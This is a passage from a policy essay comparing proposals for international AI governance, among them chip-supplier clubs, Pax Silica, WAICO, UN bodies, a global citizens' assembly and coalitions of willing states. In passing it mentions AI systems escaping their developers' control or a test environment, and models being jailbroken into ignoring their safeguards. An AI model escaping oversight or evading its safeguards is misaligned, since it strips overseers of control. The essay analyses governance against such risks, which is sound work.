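Two months before Belfield, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a similar bargain in *Chips for Peace*. The name recalls Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN, in which he proposed spreading the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while containing its dangers. The United States and its democratic allies would adopt safety standards for their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and work together to prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading. Other countries' access to chips and related infrastructure could depend on whether they followed the safety rules, according to *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary on the plan in Harvard Law School's JOLT Digest.

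Sharing the technology would attract poorer countries, but an American government might resist it. The commentary supports the plan but asks what the United States would gain from giving others its most advanced technology, since some recipients might contribute nothing in return or even use it against America. It answers that China may make such an offer if the United States doesn't.

Robert Trager and colleagues made a slightly earlier proposal, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), for an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, not firms or individual models. Members would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made using AI, and could also stop selling those countries chips. Belfield considers this proposal close to his own. It is modelled on the aviation and maritime organisations and the Financial Action Task Force, which judge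 how well a government supervises its own industry. Belfield's agency would examine companies and data centres more directly, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants.

Reviewing governments rather than firms takes fewer inspectors and keeps commercial secrets within the country, but a government that wanted to protect a national champion might pass the review with good laws and weak enforcement. Unlike chip controls, the import ban would still hurt a country that made all its own chips and wanted to sell abroad. The ban would be difficult to apply, because customs officers can count processors in a crate but have no obvious way to tell whether an uncertified AI system helped to design a toy or write accounting software.

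| Scheme | What a member gains | What a member owes | What an outsider loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement, with the agency | Advanced chips in quantity, help with skills and infrastructure | Regulation of frontier training, chip tracking and eventually audits | Large purchases of advanced chips |
| Chips for Peace | A share in the benefits of AI, access to chips | Safety standards at home, joint action against uncontrolled spread | Chips and other AI infrastructure |
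| Jurisdictional certification | Access to members' markets for goods made with AI | Regulation that passes review, trade bans on uncertified countries | Those markets, and possibly chips |

Supplier states such as the Netherlands or South Korea would lose sales to every uncertified customer and get mainly reassurance, along with the goodwill of the United States, in return. Belfield thinks concern about China and alliance politics already lead them to accept such losses. Whether they would also accept them to punish a friendly country for lax regulation is less certain.

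### Pax Silica

The nearest thing to a suppliers' club today is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in Washington in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists the first seven signatories as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD sent guests to the first summit.

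Pax Silica's membership grew quickly, reaching 25 signatories by August 2026 by ITIF's count. The EU signed on 25 June, and by then the list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also included the Netherlands, Germany, India, Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Several of the newcomers have minerals, energy or money to offer but no advanced chip factories. Accounts differ on whether to count Taiwan, whose statehood is contested. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts it as a participant alongside 24 countries and the EU.

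The signatories of the founding declaration agreed to reduce dependence on unreliable suppliers, protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern" and give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They mentioned trustworthy AI systems only in passing. At a second summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which committed them, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), to favour growth over strict regulation of AI. Members of Belfield's club would have to commit to almost the opposite.

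A smaller group went further on November 15th, when the seven original signatories, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. Neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan, home of TSMC, signed. The ten signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security. A central aim is to stop sensitive knowledge from leaking, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). The declaration creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade bans, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) pointed out.

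Pax Silica's funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. The same article describes a planned cargo verification system, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million in American support. It would combine shipping records with customs declarations to identify suspicious shipments. Bean thinks the system could help enforce export controls on AI chips. If so, it would be the part of Pax Silica most similar to Belfield's registry, although it would track shipments through ports rather than chips for as long as they are in use.

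Pax Silica secures supply chains and does not oversee AI. It has no standards for models and no inspectors, and its members can buy chips without regulating their developers. In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it had no licensing requirements. Bean judged that, even as an economic initiative, it had produced few tangible results by the second half of the year. Critics had called it unfocused and too centred on the United States. It does show that Washington can bring most of the important suppliers together within a few months, as a safety club would also require.

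Officials have considered making membership of Pax Silica more demanding by requiring countries to stay out of rival initiatives. After China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in July, the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters saw an undated copy, and its report appeared in The Jerusalem Post (2026). In the draft, officials describe signing Pax Silica as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and say a country cannot also belong to rival initiatives. They do not name China, but an American official told Reuters that the point was that "you can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both groups. Reuters could not tell whether the department would send the letter or change it first.

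If the policy took effect as drafted, Kazakhstan could lose its place in the club for signing an agreement in Shanghai, while another member could let its companies train dangerous models without penalty. A government can use the threat of exclusion for only a limited number of purposes at once. A country that has already given up its ties with China to stay in the club may be unwilling to accept inspections too, and the suppliers may not want to expel it for refusing.

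### Export controls as a lever

The United States has restricted chip exports since October 2022, with controls aimed mainly at China, and other suppliers later adopted their own. Belfield judged in 2024 that the controls had mostly succeeded in limiting China's ability to buy or build the best chips, and that smuggling was relatively small. Suppliers can therefore coordinate, at least against a country they all regard as a threat.

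Using chips to influence everyone else has proved harder. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped the number of advanced AI chips that many of them could buy. Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* recounts that critics in the semiconductor industry and elsewhere called the rule unrealistic and unenforceable, and that Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO allies, objected to it. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. A safety club would also have to sort countries into those that may buy chips freely and those that may not, but it would sort them by their laws. This might make the result easier to defend, since a government can change its laws more easily than its place in American strategy. But some allies would still fail to qualify at first, and American chip companies would still lobby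 against losing them as customers.

A report from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping some form of tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and for using chips to strike deals with countries that lean towards neither power. It warned that overly tight controls would cut American companies off from large markets, while overly loose ones would allow large-scale smuggling and move data centres abroad. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing to build data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards that included keeping those countries from overtaking the United States in compute.

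These are the kind of bargain Belfield has in mind, because a buyer accepts conditions to get chips. But the conditions protect the chips and the American lead, and do not cover how anyone trains or tests a model. No government has yet been refused chips because its AI regulation was too weak, so the central promise of the suppliers' club is still untested.

Denying chips also has a limited effect even when it works. A country that can buy no new chips falls behind the frontier, but it keeps the chips it has, and better algorithms make them more useful. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate cited in the draft treaty, then after two years the same cluster could train a model that would have needed nine times as many chips at the start. Denial therefore puts strong pressure on a government that wants its companies to compete with the best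 in the world, but much less on one that only needs to reach some fixed and dangerous level of capability, because it delays that government without stopping it. Belfield concedes that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his institutions, as would advances in training models across many sites.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent

Belfield models his agreement mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group more closely resembles a club of sellers. The group was a response to India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The following year, seven supplier states began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, on which buyers had no vote. The group published its guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 members, which apply the guidelines through their own export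 laws.

The first seven members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group included the Soviet Union, despite the Cold War, and France, which did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. They qualified because they could supply nuclear goods, and one major seller outside the group could have made the others' controls ineffective. By the same reasoning, a chip club needs every country that can export advanced chips in quantity. A club without China would nearly meet that condition today, but how long that remains true depends on Chinese output. The nuclear group admitted China in 2004, when it had become an important supplier.

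The group's history is less encouraging on speed and consistency. Members did not agree until 1992 to require IAEA safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, not just on the items they sold, as a general condition of supply. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, they exempted India, the country whose test had led them to organise. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or given up its weapons, but it had become a valuable partner and customer. An AI club would be similarly tempted to make exceptions for any large buyer that its leading member wanted as a partner.

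The controls also did not stop every determined state. Pakistan built centrifuges with designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts that his network bought abroad, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The restrictions probably delayed Pakistan's program by years and made it much more expensive. Such a delay is valuable if the club uses the time well, but it falls far short of prevention.

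### Whether exclusion creates a second bloc

Chinese officials and newspapers object to all such clubs. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, describes the ten signatories as an exclusive small circle that is blockading the AI supply chain. It argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' companies of markets. The State Department had already answered this charge when it launched Pax Silica, saying the initiative was "not about isolating others" (quoted in The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*). That is hard to reconcile with the draft letter. Reuters reported that the United States hoped to deny China resources in the AI race by making countries choose sides.

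The more serious safety worry is that excluded countries will build their own chips and the suppliers will lose all influence over them. The JOLT Digest commentary raises this danger and adds that such countries might form rival coalitions. To some extent they already have, since China's organisation began with 29 signatories, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). If China eventually has advanced chips to spare, a country that fails certification could buy from Chinese companies and ignore the club's standards.

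Belfield replies that existing export controls already give China every reason to build its own chip industry, even without a safety agreement. He also thinks that self-sufficiency is years, if not decades, away. His best point is that a conditional rule would be milder than the current controls. Nothing China does about AI safety will get it the best chips today, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement would let any country regain access by proving that it was regulating AI properly.

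This is a good answer if the offer is believable. China would have to accept the judgement of an agency staffed largely by American allies, then trust Washington to keep selling chips once the agency approved. Little in American policy since 2022 would encourage that trust, and a government that doubted the promise would be wise to keep building chip factories while it negotiated. The offer should appeal more to countries such as Saudi Arabia or Brazil, which have no prospect of making frontier chips and do not expect the United States to treat them as enemies. A suppliers' club could therefore help considerably to spread regulation among countries that buy its members' chips, but it would do little to bind China, the country most able to manage without them.

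As a remedy, the JOLT Digest commentary recommends inviting countries that are not like-minded but could one day become technologically self-sufficient, before they do so. China fits that description better than any other country, so the club would no longer consist only of allies.

OpenAI has suggested a body of this mixed kind. On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. He compared it to the IAEA, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He said one way to create it would be to connect the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the safety institutes other countries are setting up.

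Belfield would also build his agency out of those institutes. Lehane, however, spoke of using America's lead in AI to create the body, and the report mentions no rule on chip exports. Without one, China would have less reason to join or stay. American leadership might also deter a government that wants to lead an organisation of its own. At home, White House officials had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

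## The view that every state should be able to join from the start

If a suppliers' club or a pact between two powers set the rules, most governments would have no part in writing them but would have to live with the results. Supporters of open membership think this would be unfair and would not work.

Supporters of this view argue that everyone bears the risks, whether or not their country has an AI industry. Borders would do little to protect Ghana or Bolivia from a pandemic engineered with the help of AI, or from a system that had escaped its developers' control. In September 2026 Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). People who face a danger of that size have a strong claim to some say in how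 others manage it.

An excluded state also has little reason to comply. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and a government that had no vote may suspect that the rules exist to protect the leading states' advantage. India, for example, rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely because it permanently divides its parties into five recognised nuclear powers and everyone else.

Finally, any state may one day host advanced development. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continues, it will fall by a factor of 243 (3^5) in five years, and a training run that takes 10,000 H100s today would then take about 41, which a university could afford. An agency made up of today's leaders would have to recruit the other states just as they became able to develop advanced AI and so had something to lose by joining.

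### What the United Nations can do

Nearly every state already belongs to the UN, so it would not have to recruit members. Its present arrangements for AI go back to an advisory body that Guterres set up in October 2023, whose members served in a personal capacity. The body's report, *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024; in English, *Governing AI for Humanity*), examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. It found that seven states took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), took part in none.

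The advisory body made seven recommendations (GZERO Media, *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*). They did not include an agency with inspectors, though the members thought states might have to consider one if the risks became more serious. Two of the seven led to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly agreed on terms for both in August 2025.

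The panel's first report found that AI development is concentrated. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the summary by Tanner and colleagues. The panel also found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It warned that waiting for clear evidence of a danger may leave too little time to act.

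The panel has a three-year mandate to publish annual reports and shorter briefs. It has no special access to the companies it writes about, because a General Assembly resolution cannot require developers to share their files. At a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, experts complained that outsiders know little about how the leading developers manage risk internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish.

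The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments that companies, researchers and civil society also attend. Its organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions before the first session, which was held on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part only at working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

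The next session takes place in New York in May 2027, and the present mandate provides for none after that. In the ten months between the two sessions, at the rate the panel reported, the agents' capacity would grow by a factor of between

2^(10/7) ≈ 2.7 and 2^(10/4) ≈ 5.7

The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that the UN's AI initiatives cannot lead to binding law, and observed in August that nobody there was discussing a treaty. The first claim is probably too strong, since the same governments could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations at any time, though they have not done so yet.

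### The September debates

Leaders used much stronger language when the General Assembly opened in September. On Monday, the scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and its co-signatories issued their call for control of frontier models. On Tuesday, Guterres asked for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for tighter controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes these exchanges and Wednesday's Security Council meeting, where Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

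The Security Council could legally do much more, because unlike the General Assembly it can bind every UN member without waiting for anyone to ratify a treaty. In 2004 it used this power to require all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle require every state to regulate large training runs. But any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto such a decision. The UN's quickest route to universal rules therefore depends on the same two governments as the draft treaty does.

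The experts at the July discussion had expected little of substance from the Assembly unless the two countries first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. The UN will also lose its most prominent advocate of AI governance when Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His September speech to the Assembly was his last as Secretary-General, and Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, reported that he also urged leaders to overhaul UN institutions that were struggling to cope. His successor will inherit the one-year target for a framework that Guterres set in Barbados.

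### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also pursued open membership, but through a new organisation outside the UN. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Guterres attended. Eight more states signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists all the signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

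| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe, Russia and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
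| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

The total had reached 38 by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The July list includes no G7 state, nor does it include India, South Korea or the Netherlands. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 states have nearly half of the world's territory and population, though on current figures their share of the population is closer to 40%.

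Magliveras goes through the agreement, which covers only civilian AI, article by article. Its stated purposes are to make AI available to all, widen cooperation, narrow the gap in access between rich and poor countries, and address risks together. The organisation is supposed to match members that need AI services with members that can supply them, help countries build skills, and encourage joint research and open-source software. It should also coordinate members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and promote convergence with the UN's work.

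The organisation has a Council, in which the members take decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if it fails, can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members. With 37 members, the quorum would be 25, and if all 25 voted, 17 votes would be enough, which is fewer than half of the membership. Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union. The Council can also accept money from companies and individuals, as long as it does not distort the organisation's aims, so an AI developer could in principle donate.

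Any state may apply to join. The agreement sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. A member can leave with a year's notice. The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, no matter whose. China's legislature provided the first on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The other two may follow soon. The International Organization for Mediation (2025), another body that China promoted, came into being three months after its signing ceremony, once China, Nicaragua and Venezuela had ratified its convention. Nicaragua and Venezuela are also founders of WAICO.

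With such a low threshold, the organisation will almost certainly start, but it could start very small. Magliveras worries that with three members it would in effect be a bilateral arrangement. Two members would make a quorum, and one vote could pass a decision if the other member abstained.

The agreement provides for almost no oversight. None of the organisation's functions would allow it to inspect a data centre, license a training run or limit the size of one. Members undertake to cooperate on risks, a much weaker commitment than submitting to checks. Magliveras thinks that the Council could eventually issue binding principles without a new treaty, but the organisation's founders have announced no such plan. Their early plans are mostly practical. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026),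 lists training for developing countries, regional cooperation centres and a weather warning system that uses AI. She sees the organisation mainly as a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries. Some participants in the July discussion called it more of an "optics exercise".

### Whether wide membership weakens the duties

Governments accept an invitation more readily when accepting requires little of them. All 193 UN members could take part in Geneva because attendance committed them to nothing, and WAICO has attracted dozens of signatures by promising help and imposing hardly any obligations. If either body now proposed compulsory inspections, some members would object, and others would probably leave. WAICO is especially unlikely to propose them because it stresses national sovereignty.

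The Chemical Weapons Convention is one exception to this pattern. It has 193 parties, and all of them must declare any stockpiles and relevant factories and admit inspectors. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest stockpiles, agreed to destroy most of theirs in 1990, two years before negotiators finished the convention. A treaty can therefore combine wide membership with strict duties, at least once the main holders have decided to accept those duties, which the main holders of advanced AI have not done.

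The second weakness is that an organisation open to all may still lack most of the compute. On the panel's figures, the United States has about 75% of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share 10%. WAICO has China's 15% and probably little more, because most of its other members have limited technological capabilities, as SESEC point out. Even if every state except the United States joined, the organisation would cover only about a quarter. The United States and China both belong to the UN, but neither has given the UN any authority over its own chips.

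If most of the world's governments voted for a cap on training runs in an organisation without the United States, the cap would not cover three-quarters of the relevant hardware.

### The reply from legitimacy and capacity

Defenders of open membership answer that governments will accept strict rules later only if the institution has broad membership early on. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a fair example. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the first drafts, but other states then secured a commitment to pursue nuclear disarmament and a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Without those additions, far fewer countries would have agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Critics still fault the treaty because the nuclear powers have been slow to disarm, but nearly all of its members have stayed. An AI treaty that asked a hundred governments to accept inspections would need to offer them something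 comparable, and they are more likely to get it if they take part in the drafting.

The argument from capacity is more practical. A country cannot apply a safety standard if it has nobody who can test a model or read a developer's risk assessment. *From Shanghai to the World* (CISS, 2026), a commentary from Tsinghua University, praised WAICO for giving the Global South a stronger voice and welcomed an offer of 5,000 specialised training places for developing countries. Xi has presented this kind of help as a way to prevent a "new historical injustice". Governments also put capacity-building first in their submissions to the UN, so an agency that offered only restrictions would probably attract few of them.

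Countries with few chips also have some power, because they can restrict access to their markets. Aguirre wants every government to shut out AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements, and to make the rest obtain licences before they develop or release a system. Losing one small country's market would hardly matter to a frontier developer, but losing a hundred might. This is probably the best argument that wide membership could influence the United States even if it did not join, although no body open to all states has yet asked its members to restrict market access like this.

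Whether WAICO itself would be a legitimate forum is a separate question. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, another of the experts in CEIAS, argues that China wants the organisation to spread a model of governance in which states control information and human rights law has little force. China, as host, would also be by far the strongest member, and many of the others would depend on it for models and equipment. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

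Blablová still sees a possible gain for safety. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. Those models are spreading quickly because they are cheap and anyone can download them. If WAICO encouraged more rigorous testing, users in many countries would benefit. That would be an achievement in setting standards and would require neither American membership nor inspectors, but it would not slow development at the frontier.

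### A citizens' assembly for the world

Even an agency with 193 members would represent only governments, some of which do not represent their people. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, wants to give ordinary people a direct say. Landemore (2023), writing with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, argued for putting randomly selected citizens at the centre of AI governance. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) sets out a fuller plan.

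The plan has three tiers, so that a draft constitution would exist even if there were no time to finish the later ones. In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. In the second, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as moderators. Meta ran a smaller exercise of this kind in 2022, with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. In the third, citizens' assemblies would meet in every country and region and send their conclusions to a global assembly, preferably convened by the UN, which could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

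Landemore admits that the first tier would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and the companies would own the tools that summarised users' views. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, the three services whose reach she cites, also do not officially operate in mainland China, so Chinese companies would have to run the consultation there.

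The finished constitution would have roughly the status of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, and violators' reputations would suffer. Landemore expects that a state which refused to take part would also face more concrete penalties, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable arrangements for buying chips. An assembly has no chips to withhold, so the states that supply them would have to impose the second penalty.

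In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, again written with Tang, Landemore (2026) connects the assembly to the race between companies and countries. The essay compares the race to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Several hunters can catch a stag if all of them keep to their posts, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare alone, the stag escapes. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for a temporary lead. Because everyone prefers the stag, they will cooperate without being forced if they are assured that the others will too.

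Suppose that a share of the stag is worth twice as much as a hare. A hunter should then stay if the chance that all the others stay is above one half. With one other hunter who is 90% reliable, the hunter should stay. With seven such hunters acting independently, the chance falls to 0.9^7, or about 48%, and the hunter should leave. If verification raised each hunter's reliability to 99%, the chance would rise to about 93%. More participants therefore make a slowdown harder to sustain, but good verification can more than make up for it. Only states able to race count as hunters, so admitting a state like Lesotho to an agency would not add to the difficulty.

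Landemore and Tang argue that assurance needs both verification and a witness all sides find credible. Evaluators who work under agreements with the companies and judge them by the companies' own risk thresholds would not convince a rival government. They therefore want a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

All of this depends on whether governments prefer a shared slowdown to keeping a lead, as the stag hunt assumes. A government that values its lead more will keep racing however reliable its rival is, and Trump's reluctance to put American leadership at risk suggests that he may value the lead more. An assembly of ordinary citizens could judge how much risk is acceptable or what AI should be for, but its members could not easily work out why a model had escaped its test environment, and they would be too slow to direct the response.

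Selecting the members would also be difficult. If organisers drew 1,000 people in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China and 40 from the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power of the largest machines. The organisers would need the Chinese government's permission to recruit and meet in China, and American officials would doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely.

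## The view that willing states should begin without the largest powers

An organisation open to every state has to wait for its most reluctant members, and on AI those include the United States. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that, ahead of the G20 summit in Miami, a White House official said Washington would press other governments not to create new oversight bodies for AI. A smaller group of states that already want such a body could start without waiting for the others. Supporters accept that this group would lack most of the world's AI chips, but they object to giving two governments a veto over anything the rest might do.

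The best argument for this view is that an international agency takes years to set up. The IAEA needed thirteen years to settle its model agreement on inspections, as Belfield noted. If a serious accident in 2029 persuaded the United States and China to support an agency, one founded in 2027 could offer them trained staff and tested procedures. Without it, they would have to start from nothing during a crisis.

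The willing states also have their own reasons to act. The United States and China both use technology and standards to gain influence abroad, according to Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026). This has already affected other countries. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an American export-control decision. The Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that Dutch and other European users had abruptly lost access, and that Europe had no say in the decision and no way to appeal.

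The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows that this approach can work. Canada and a group of mostly small and medium-sized states negotiated it in about a year, outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member can block a decision. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, but the treaty entered into force in 1999 and more than 160 states joined. It also shows the approach's main weakness, which is that members may leave if they fear a state that stayed out. In 2025, five members that border Russia or its ally Belarus gave notice that they would leave because they feared Russia, which had kept its mines. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which were among the five, also signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI. An agreement to test AI models would strain its members less than an agreement not to build them, because testing would not deprive them of a weapon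 that a hostile neighbour keeps.

### The call for control of frontier AI models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the call, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The number of countries had risen from 20 to 21 when the Dutch government published the statement on 22 September, a day after its launch.

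The signatories make three demands, each addressed to someone different:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These must include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
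3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution, which could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The power to convene states is the most unusual of these functions. For example, members might agree that a model able to do AI research without human help should trigger a meeting. If a developer's tests showed that its new model had this ability and outside evaluators confirmed it, the institution would call governments together to decide what to do. The signatories left open what governments might then decide, who would set the thresholds, and how members would vote. They also set no deadline. The cautious verb "explore" probably helped to attract signatures.

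Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, pointed out that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were all missing from the September call. The absence of France, Japan and the UK may not mean much, because they signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety seven weeks later, and its text cites the call as one of the efforts that helped prepare for it.

| Region | First signatories of the September call | Signatories of the Paris Declaration, November |
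|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain | Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway, United Kingdom |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore | Japan |
| Middle East | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | Sierra Leone |
| North America | Canada | Canada |

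A founding group drawn from both columns would include several rich economies, among them the Netherlands, home of ASML. It would also have ties to both camps. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan have signed the agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization, while Australia, Singapore, Germany and others belong to the American-led Pax Silica. These ties could help the group bring in China and the United States later. They also make its members vulnerable to pressure, since American officials have considered telling Pax Silica's members to stay out of rival initiatives.

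### Britain's plan for the G20

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a worldwide AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He told reporters in September that Britain's relationships with the EU, the US and China, and the expertise of its AI Security Institute, would let it act as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). At the UN, he called for a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. Trump had rejected any such scheme there a few hours earlier (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

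By the end of November, Burnham's plan was called the Manchester Compact and had four principles, listed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit.

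Burnham was responding partly to a letter from the institute, which he read to a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might be embedded in the laboratories.

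A G20 agreement would include the largest powers, because the US and China are both members. But the G20 works by consensus, so either could block an agreement, and Britain would then have to choose between a weaker text and a smaller group. The smaller group has a recent precedent, since most of the other members adopted a declaration at the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 despite a US boycott. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Politico, calls Burnham's project a "coalition of the willing" and compares it to Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The comparison is somewhat generous to the plan, because the American government wanted a joint response to the crisis in 2009 but is asking its partners not to build anything in 2026.

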